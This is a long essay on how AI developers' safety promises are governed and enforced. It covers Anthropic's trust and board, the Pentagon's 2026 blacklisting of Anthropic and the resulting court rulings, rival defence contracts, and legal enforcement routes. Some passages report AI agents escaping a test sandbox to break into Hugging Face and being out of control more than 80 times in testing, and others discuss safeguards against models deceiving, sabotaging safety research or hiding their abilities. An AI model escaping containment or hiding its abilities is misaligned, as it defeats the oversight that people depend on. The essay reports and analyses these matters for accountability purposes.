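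A trust that the founders cannot dismiss protects a safety promise better than founder control does, because the promise also restrains the founders. Founder control is still useful as a second safeguard, since it would stop a financially motivated buyer from replacing three directors and careless trustees from rewriting the charter. The weakness in Anthropic's design is that founders and employees have a way to override both safeguards.

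The balance will change when the founders leave. Once the Class F share is gone, Anthropic will divide its board into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms, and the trust will keep its power to elect a majority. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. The trust's choice of trustees over the next few years may therefore matter more than anything else it does while the founders are in charge.

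Neither the trustees nor the founders can cancel Anthropic's financial obligations by vote, so a board that halted the company's most profitable model would still have to pay its suppliers. According to Zinner, Anthropic kept about $117 billion from the offering and a private sale of stock, but about $70.7 billion of its contractual commitments fall due in the twelve months from 30 September 2026. Amazon owns 14.6% of the company and Google owns 13.4%, but their shares carry no general vote. Suppliers also have contractual rights over financing and unpaid rent, though Zinner found no evidence that any supplier has used those rights to pressure the company.

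## What happens to a promise when the customer is a defence agency

A government customer, unlike a supplier seeking payment, can press a company to change what its product may do. If the company refuses, a defence ministry can also use legal powers that no private customer has.

### Civilian agencies test models and defence agencies buy them

Governments mostly make their AI safety agreements through civilian bodies. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities such as hacking, under voluntary agreements with developers. It has no power to write or veto a military contract. The Department of Defense, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025, buys AI for the armed forces and negotiates which uses its contracts allow. It could therefore demand that a developer drop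 a limit on military use even if the developer had kept all its agreements with the center.

The European Union wrote a similar division into law. Its AI Act does not apply to systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a company sells a model to hospitals and builds a special version for an army, the Act covers only the hospital product. It would also cover the army's version if the army later lent that version to the police or another civilian service. EU governments had insisted on keeping control of national security.

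Different parts of a government may also treat the same company in opposite ways. In April 2026, while the Pentagon was defending its decision to blacklist Anthropic, senior White House officials were discussing with Amodei how the government could use the company's new Mythos model. News reports at the time said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using the model. So anyone relying on a promise made to a civilian body should check whether it covers military customers.

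### The demand that Anthropic drop its limits

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts of the dispute, most of which both sides accept. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. Anthropic's terms for this work were looser than its commercial ones and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. They always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks people without a human decision.

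In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered it to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Mowshowitz, in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, calls that language highly unusual.

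Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products might let someone sabotage or spy on military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing industry for national defence, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, since one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

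On 26 February, Amodei refused to give the Pentagon the access it wanted. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, he stressed that Anthropic had been the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. He wrote that the company accepted that the military makes military decisions, but could not "in good conscience" provide that access.

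At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred any company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, the ban would have stopped a firm that sells boots to the army from using Claude for its accounts.

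The formal letter arrived on 4 March and was narrower. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. Also on 4 March, Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon, sent Amodei new draft terms and told him, "we are very close here". They did not reach an agreement, and the department's chief information officer soon ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

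Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with worries about the designation. Some of the public supported Anthropic, briefly making Claude the most downloaded app in Apple's store, according to The Decoder.

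### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, which send challenges to different courts. Anthropic sued in both on 9 March.

| | Section 3252 of the military procurement code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk it covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so that it fails to work |
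| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Early ruling | 26 March: judge suspends the designation | 8 April: judges refuse to suspend it |
| Main ruling | 27 August: judge strikes it down | 25 September: judges uphold it, 2–1 |

In San Francisco, Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. The Pentagon's written case was a four-page memo by Michael, who warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation. But Anthropic provided unrebutted evidence that it cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has it. The government also conceded that Claude was inherently no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Its remaining claim was that it could not "trust" the company. Lin also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.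 *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that she left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier.

The Washington judges saw the same events differently. In April they had weighed possible financial harm to one company against judicial interference in how the military gets AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September the majority held that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the judges as saying that the legal definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic has no hidden switch, but it shapes Claude's behaviour when training each new version, and the Pentagon cannot use old versions forever. The judges also found that the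 Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in dissent that the law is aimed at deception and subversion, not at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

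The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, so the two rulings are compatible on that point, but they conflict on why the government acted. Lin relied heavily on the timing of the measures and on Trump's and Hegseth's own posts, in which they attacked the company's "arrogance" and ideology. The majority's account also has some support, because Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without being blacklisted, and the penalties came only after it refused the contract term.

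On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The court had not decided by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

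For now, the 2018 law bars the Pentagon and its contractors from using Claude for Pentagon work. Other federal agencies may use Claude, and contractors may use it for business unrelated to the Pentagon. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that in September the department was about to finish moving its classified AI work to other suppliers.

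### Who should set limits on lawful military use

The government argues mainly from democratic authority. Voters choose the president, who commands the armed forces, and Congress and the courts decide what the armed forces may lawfully do, but nobody elected Amodei. Hegseth told him that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", according to MeriTalk.

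There is also the practical argument that an officer planning an operation needs to know that a tool will work, and cannot stop to ask whether the supplier considers the operation prohibited. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Defense News, 2026) reports that the appeals court took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, writes for the America First Policy Institute, which supports the Pentagon's position. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of essential technology keeping control over lawful uses of it.

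According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time for permission to cross one of the two limits. He treated this as a demand for a role in military decisions. Lin read it as an offer to make exceptions, and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say in operations beyond its usage policy. Even if she is right, an officer in a hurry might find such a call unworkable.

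Anthropic's case rests partly on what it knows about its product. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. He also argued that AI makes kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. For example, US agencies can often buy records of people's movements from data brokers without a warrant. An analyst could once study only a few of those people at a time, but a model could assemble a profile of each of them, and using it that way might be lawful.

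Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department has "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, the two limits would have restricted the department little. But his statement is not binding, and the meaning of "lawful" can change. The main US rule on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite. A supplier that accepts "all lawful uses" therefore agrees to whatever the rules later permit, including rules its customer writes.

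Congress would be a better place to settle these limits than a usage policy, which executives can change whenever they like without answering to voters. Until Congress acts, the Pentagon has a good case for buying from someone else. It has a much weaker case for punishing the company that refused, especially since Amodei had repeatedly offered to help move the Pentagon's work to another supplier.

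Anthropic passed the override check in February because it refused and accepted the consequences. But the company had already given up most of its restrictions during the talks, so the customer got much of what it wanted before the refusal. Amodei's refusal also protected people only from misuse of Claude. Hegseth had told him that the department had many other vendors, and one of them signed within hours.

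### The terms OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on the night of 27 February. It named three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. But OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* quotes a contract that lets the department use its system "for all lawful purposes". The clause on autonomous weapons applies only where law, regulation or department policy already requires human control. The Decoder mainly criticises the phrase "all lawful" for leaving plenty of room for interpretation.

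OpenAI relies more on how it delivers the model. The Pentagon can use it only through the cloud, where OpenAI runs its own safety software, including classifiers that flag prohibited requests. OpenAI does not install the model on "edge devices" such as drones. In the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI's statement on their agreement with the US Department of War*, the company criticised other laboratories for relying mainly on usage policies. The criticism had some merit, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its policy. But a classifier checks only the request and cannot detect the purpose behind it. If an analyst asks the model to match 10,000 names with addresses, the task could be a check on benefit payments or the start of a surveillance list.

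Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in a leaked memo to staff. Altman conceded within days that the announcement had looked rushed, and OpenAI added wording against the deliberate surveillance of Americans. Both are to OpenAI's credit, but the addition also shows that the company signed before it had finished working out the terms.

Google and xAI have published much less. Axios reported in February 2026 that xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified systems. The Information reported in April that Google had signed a classified agreement allowing any lawful government purpose. Under the reported terms, the system is not intended for mass domestic surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google has no right to veto lawful operations.

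| Developer | Permitted uses | Limits | Means of enforcing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, until 2026 | Most national security work | No mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare | Contract only |
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | Three red lines, which partly depend on existing law and policy | Contract, and safety software in the cloud |
| Google | Reportedly any lawful government purpose | Reportedly a statement of what the system is not intended for | Reportedly no veto over lawful operations |
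| xAI | Reportedly all lawful uses | None made public | None made public |

It is unclear who approved these terms inside the three companies. Altman announced OpenAI's terms, and there appears to be no public record of a vote by its board or its Safety and Security Committee. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned in March and said her objection was mainly about governance, because the company had announced the deal before defining its safeguards. At xAI the decision was effectively Musk's, whoever signed. At Google, hundreds of employees addressed their objections to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, which suggests they held him responsible. Anthropic at least requires its Responsible Scaling Officer to check major contracts against its safety policy, but that policy does not contain the two limits on military use.

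In March, some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief in the Washington court to support Anthropic and give their views on the Pentagon's demand. They had no power to change what their own employers had signed.

### Google's pledge not to build weapons

Google had once made a broader promise than any of these. In 2017 it began work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a letter against it, some resigned, and Google decided not to renew the contract. In June 2018 Pichai published AI principles that listed applications Google would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose is to injure people and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Google added that it would continue to work with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity and search and rescue.

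Google removed the list on 4 February 2025 and announced new principles in a blog post by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president. They wrote that democracies should lead AI development amid global competition, and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, but does not rule out weapons.

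Google had serious reasons to change its 2018 list, but they did not require it to remove the whole list at once. Many people who had accepted the list changed their minds about defence work after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and Google's rivals had already loosened their own rules. OpenAI, for instance, dropped its general ban on military use in January 2024. Google could still have allowed defensive systems and kept the ban on surveillance.

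Parul Koul, a Google engineer and president of the Alphabet Workers Union, complained to Wired that the company had dropped the commitment without input from its employees or the public. Staff objections had helped to produce the pledge in 2018, but in 2025 they came after the change, and Google did not reverse it. The pledge had no amendment rule, notice period or requirement to consult an outside party, so it lasted only as long as management supported it. Its early history shows that employees can force a company to make a commitment, but Google's staff would have had to stay equally organised for years to keep this one.

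### What a developer can see after delivery

Palantir, a data analysis company, became one of the main contractors for Maven after Google left. By 2026 the system reportedly ran Claude, among other software. Anthropic supplied the model to Palantir, and Palantir served the Pentagon, so there were two organisations between Anthropic's usage policy and the officers using Claude.

Anthropic could see little of such use, according to Lin's order. It cannot read the Pentagon's prompts, change a model after delivery or shut it down. The government version of Claude gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the software that produces them cannot block anything. If an officer had used Claude to track Americans, the company would probably have learned of it from a journalist.

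A supplier can take a risk just by asking how a defence agency uses its product. On 3 January 2026 US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and press reports said that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about the use of its technology in the operation. The Pentagon held this against Anthropic, and Michael cited it as a reason to doubt that the company's software would keep working. Anthropic suggested that the Pentagon had misunderstood the exchange, and Amodei had told officials before the designation that the company did not object to that use. It is unclear from the public record what the executive said to Palantir.

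The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February, the day after Trump's ban. Newsweek reported in November that Maven helped the US military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Nobody has publicly established that Claude played any part in choosing the school as a target.

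The Next Web reported in June that Amodei said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. He also said that a human makes the final decision. His ignorance is believable given what the company can see, but it weakens that assurance. If Anthropic cannot tell whether Claude was involved, it cannot check from its own records how carefully a person reviewed the result. An officer who approves hundreds of suggested targets in a day still makes the final decision, in a sense, but may have less than a minute for each.

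OpenAI's cloud arrangement should let it see more of how the Pentagon uses its model. It also gives the company more power to interfere than Anthropic had, because OpenAI can update its classifiers while the Pentagon is using the model. The Pentagon accepted this from OpenAI while telling a court that it feared interference from Anthropic. Most likely, the Pentagon cared less about technical control than about whether its supplier agreed that the customer decides what is allowed. But under the appeals court's broad reading of the 2018 law, OpenAI's classifiers could become grounds for a designation too.

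### When the government asked for more caution

Governments sometimes press a developer to be more careful. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, beginning with a short list of trusted partners. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026) reports that Altman told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during this period. Stan describes the request as the first time the US government asked an American AI company to restrict a launch before it happened.

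The request came out of talks with two civilian White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy. Both were worried about the misuse of a capable model. Four months earlier, the Pentagon had called a supplier's limits on its own product a threat to national security. The two positions are compatible because in both cases officials wanted the government, not the company, to decide who could use a model and for what.

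A customer-by-customer check could catch a dangerous buyer that OpenAI had missed. But the officials made a request rather than issuing an order under a published rule, so outsiders had no criteria for judging whether the officials approved the right customers or when the restriction should end. OpenAI could presumably have refused, but its executives may not have felt able to after seeing what happened to Anthropic.

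The episode gives anyone assessing OpenAI's own commitments a reason to ask who caused a delay before crediting the company for it. If the government requested the delay, it is little evidence of whether OpenAI would have held the model back on its own, and the next administration might ask for a faster launch.

### What to look for in a defence contract

The contract should list prohibited uses alongside the permitted ones. A clause that prohibits only what the law already prohibits adds no new restriction. If the supplier agrees to limits defined by law or department policy, it can ask for the versions in force at signing, so that the customer cannot later expand what it is allowed to do. The contract should also specify who decides borderline cases and require contractors such as Palantir to pass the same limits on to their users.

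The main monitoring question is whether anyone independent of the users sees what they do with the model. A military customer will not send secret prompts to a company's ordinary staff, but a few employees with security clearances could inspect a sample, or the department's inspector general could report how many requests had high risk scores. Claude's government version already produced such scores, so someone needed only permission to read them. The contract should state that asking about a suspected breach is not itself a breach.

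Suspension is harder because the military reasonably fears losing a tool during an operation. The parties could agree that the supplier may suspend one prohibited use, after 30 days' notice and a review by a named official, but may not interrupt an operation already under way. This would give the supplier some power over a months-long surveillance programme, the kind of domestic misuse that most worried Anthropic, though it would not stop a single quick misuse.

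Standard US procurement terms let an agency end a contract whenever it likes but generally require the contractor to keep working during a dispute. A supplier that wants its limits to hold needs its own right to leave, with a fixed period for moving the work elsewhere, as Amodei offered. No clause can stop a government from using its statutory powers, so the supplier also has to be able to afford the loss. Anthropic still sold about $94 billion of shares to the public nine months after the ban. A smaller company that earned most of its revenue from the Pentagon would probably have signed.

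## Which outside bodies can enforce the promise

Few outsiders can penalize a developer for breaking a promise as heavily as the Pentagon was able to penalize Anthropic for keeping two. To enforce a safety commitment, an outsider needs a law that makes keeping it a duty, the right to bring a case (standing), and enough evidence to prove a breach. Standing is often the hardest to get, because several of these laws give it only to a public official.

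| Route | Who can act | For what | Maximum | Known use over AI safety promises, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The state attorney general | Breaking the company's own framework, false safety statements, missing reports | $1 million per violation | No public penalty |
| New York's RAISE Act | The state attorney general | Much the same | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
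| EU AI Act | The European Commission | Failing to assess and reduce severe risks, or obstructing the Commission | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | No public fine; the power dates from August 2026 |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Unfair or deceptive practices | Usually no fine at first, then over $50,000 for each breach of an order | Subpoenas |
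| State consumer law | State attorneys general, and in California people who lost money | Unfair or deceptive practices | In California, generally $2,500 per violation, in suits by public officials | California has sued OpenAI |
| Securities law | Investors and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Materially false statements to investors | Investors' losses, plus SEC penalties | None known |
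| Contract law | Usually the other party | Breach of contract | Usually compensation, sometimes an order to perform | None known |
| Charity law | The state attorney general, sometimes directors or donors | Misuse of charitable assets | Court orders, including the return of assets | OpenAI's 2025 agreements; Musk's failed suit |

### Laws written for AI developers

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before, including their affiliates' revenue. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these companies must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. California can now fine a developer for ignoring its own framework, whereas before the developer risked only bad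 publicity.

SB 53 specifies which topics the framework must cover but lets the company set its own standard. The company must describe, among other things, its danger thresholds, its use of outside assessors and how it manages risks from models that only its own staff use. It could set a threshold that no model will reach for years and still comply.

The company can also change its framework at any time, if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days of any material change. Suppose a developer drops a required test on 1 March, releases a model without that test on 5 March and publishes the revised framework on 30 March. It could argue that it followed the framework in force throughout, though the public could read only the old one when the model was released.

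Legislators cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million before passing the bill, according to a California Legislature analysis. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in about 26 minutes. The law does not specify how to count violations, so a month of unsafe operation might be one violation or many.

SB 53 also has a gap in its reporting rules. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that OpenAI did not have to report its models' break-in at Hugging Face. Developers must report incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told KQED that he still considers it strong but thinks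 more work remains.

The state law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so a defence agency could override some of a company's duties under that law as well as its voluntary limits.

Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, but some employees can sue over retaliation. The law protects employees responsible for managing critical safety risks if they report a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with power to act on it. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and share its reports with officers and directors every quarter, so the board gets some information that the chief executive has not filtered.

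SB 53 may not protect an employee who tells METR about a danger before telling a manager or an official, because the law does not list outside evaluators among the people who can receive protected reports. This matters for disputes like the one over Tomek Korbak's dismissal from OpenAI. Legislators also removed contractors from the protections before the bill passed.

The final version of New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's SB 53. It will require large developers to follow their own published frameworks and to report safety incidents within 72 hours, while SB 53 allows 15 days for most incidents. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have barred the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed that ban and reduced the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1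 million and $3 million.

The European Union's AI Act specifies more of what developers must do. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents, regardless of their own policies. In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice that explains one way to comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter must examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must also set criteria for acceptable risk and go ahead with a model only if it meets them.

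Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still comply with the Act but has to demonstrate its compliance another way. The code sets the questions signatories must answer and the decision rule they must follow, but they choose their own criteria for acceptable risk. However, the Commission sees their unredacted frameworks and can challenge criteria that are too lax to satisfy the Act.

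The Commission can also ask a provider to restrict or withdraw a model and can fine it for refusing. The maximum fine for the developer with $20 billion in revenue would be $600 million. The public cannot bring these cases. Companies that build products on a model can complain to the Commission, and a panel of independent scientists can alert it to a dangerous model, but the Commission decides what to do.

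### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

An early test of SB 53 came within weeks, in February 2026, when the Midas Project, the watchdog group that had tracked xAI's missed deadline, accused OpenAI of breaking the law with its release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) describes this as the first launch the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity, although it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that threshold.

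The Midas Project based its allegation on SB 53's duty to comply and on OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the group alleged that the framework required special safeguards to stop models at this level from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before the release.

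OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. The company said a model needs the extra safeguards only if it has both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had shown no such autonomy in its tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. But it acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy and was relying on substitute tests. The Midas Project doubted those tests because a less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

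OpenAI also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report it published with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The timing is the weakest part of OpenAI's defence, because a duty to follow the framework restrains a company very little if the company can interpret an unclear clause in its own favour on launch day. But OpenAI did publish its interpretation, so critics had a specific claim to dispute.

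SB 53 excuses a false statement that a company made reasonably and in good faith, but this exception does not cover a failure to follow its framework. If the attorney general proved that OpenAI's framework required the safeguards, an honest misreading would not clearly be a defence, though it might reduce the penalty, which depends on how severe the violation was.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. No public action on the allegation appears to have followed. The Midas Project cannot sue OpenAI under SB 53, so a judge may never decide which reading was right.

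### Laws against deceiving the public

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI nine months later over the summer's hacking incidents. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. SB 53 could still matter, because the unfair competition law also covers business conduct that breaks another statute.

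The state is using OpenAI's safety promises as evidence against the company. Its complaint alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, while it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these allegations. In its account of the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI wrote that the incident showed a need for stronger alignment, better protection during tests and closer monitoring.

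The suit also shows how hard it can be to get evidence. Bonta's office served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI in late September. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports the state's claim that the company answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If this is true, a watchdog group with no subpoena power would have little chance of learning more.

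The older laws may also be more powerful. Courts can use them to order a company to change its conduct, whereas SB 53's enforcement clause provides only for a penalty. Penalties of $2,500 per violation can also add up to a large sum if each misleading communication counts separately. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation.

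Other states have similar powers. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* reports that four of the ten counts in Florida's suit allege deceptive or unfair practices, and that the state named Altman personally. The suit focuses more on ChatGPT as a defective product than on promises about training. In August a multistate letter from the Iowa Attorney General (2026) criticised OpenAI for failing to confirm that its supposedly isolated test environment was isolated. Such a letter has no legal force, but it warns a company that several states may be willing to sue.

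The FTC enforces a general federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that affects their choices. A false claim that a chatbot has passed a safety test could easily qualify, but a broken promise about an internal training run is harder to fit because the FTC would have to show that the promise mattered to customers. The best examples of such customers may be businesses that buy access to a model because they trust its developer.

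In mid-October 2026 the FTC confirmed subpoenaing Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios later reported that it had also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and sent similar demands to people at other AI companies. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* places the FTC's work among a growing number of official inquiries into developers' security. The FTC had announced no case against either company by early December, and an inquiry does not establish that anyone broke the law.

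The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can obtain an order forbidding further deception and seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook settled charges in 2012 that it had deceived users about privacy, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion over allegations that it had violated the resulting order. An FTC order requiring an AI developer to describe its safety practices accurately could therefore expose the developer to large penalties for later deception, even if the first deception brought no fine.

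Deception law protects people from false statements, and a company can avoid making them by changing its policy openly before it acts. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was dropping its duty to pause, so its later conduct could not deceive anyone who had read the announcement. People who had relied on the earlier promise might still complain that they were misled, but Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise it.

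### What investors can enforce

Anyone who bought Anthropic's shares in its November 2026 offering can sue if the registration statement contained a materially false statement about safety. The buyer doesn't have to prove that Anthropic intended to deceive. Directors and the banks that sold the shares may also be liable unless they can show they investigated with reasonable care.

Damages depend on how far the share price falls. Suppose the registration statement falsely said that Anthropic had carried out a certain safety test on every model, and the shares fell from $83 to $50 when the truth came out. Investors could claim up to $33 a share, or about $37 billion for all 1.127 billion shares in the offering. Anthropic could reduce this by proving that something else caused part of the fall. The amount is still far larger than any penalty available under SB 53.

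The SEC has used this route for safety claims before. In 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million, and its former chief executive $1 million, to settle charges that they had misled investors about the safety of the 737 MAX after a fatal crash. Neither admitted wrongdoing.

Securities law judges a registration statement by whether it was true when it took effect. If Anthropic accurately described its safety policy in November and abandoned it the next March, the November description would not become false. An investor would have to identify a later misleading statement and, for most claims of that kind, prove that the company made it knowingly or recklessly. Courts also tend to dismiss complaints about vague language, such as a general commitment to safety. Companies can protect themselves by warning in the prospectus that their policies may change.

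Investors also have a claim only if they lose money. If a developer breaks a safety promise by launching early and its share price rises, its shareholders have no claim, however much risk the launch imposes on everyone else.

A separate Delaware rule lets stockholders sue directors of a public benefit corporation for failing to balance profit against the public benefit. At a listed company, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offering price, $2 million would buy about 24,000 shares, so a small group of committed investors could bring a case. The plaintiffs would have to overcome the broad protection Delaware gives informed directors who have no conflict of interest.

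### Contracts, charities and Musk's lawsuit

A contract is the most direct way to make a promise enforceable, but usually only the parties can enforce it. The commitments developers made at the White House and in Seoul are not contracts with the people they were meant to protect. A hospital that buys an AI model could insist on a clause requiring an outside safety test and sue if the developer skipped it. A patient generally could not sue unless the contract was meant to give patients that right.

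People injured by a model can sue the developer for negligence or under product liability law, even if it promised nothing. A broken promise may help them show that the developer knew about the danger. But they normally can't sue until the harm has happened, which is a serious limitation when the promise is about preventing a catastrophe.

Charity law offers another way to enforce OpenAI's promises, because state attorneys general supervise the nonprofit that controls it. A petition on the San Francisco Foundation's website argues that California can protect OpenAI's charitable assets even though the nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, because it built up those assets in California and has its main office there. California Attorney General Rob Bonta used his office's authority to secure safety concessions in OpenAI's 2025 restructuring.

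The petition cites *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons*, a 1964 case in which the California Supreme Court allowed a minority of a charity's trustees to sue the majority. A dissenting director of the OpenAI Foundation might be able to bring a similar suit, though the Foundation's Delaware incorporation could complicate it.

Elon Musk sued as a donor to enforce OpenAI's original mission. He had given the nonprofit about $38 million in its early years and claimed that OpenAI had deceived him by taking his money and then abandoning its nonprofit purpose. A jury rejected his suit in 2026 because he had waited too long to file it, according to The Sacramento Bee (2026).

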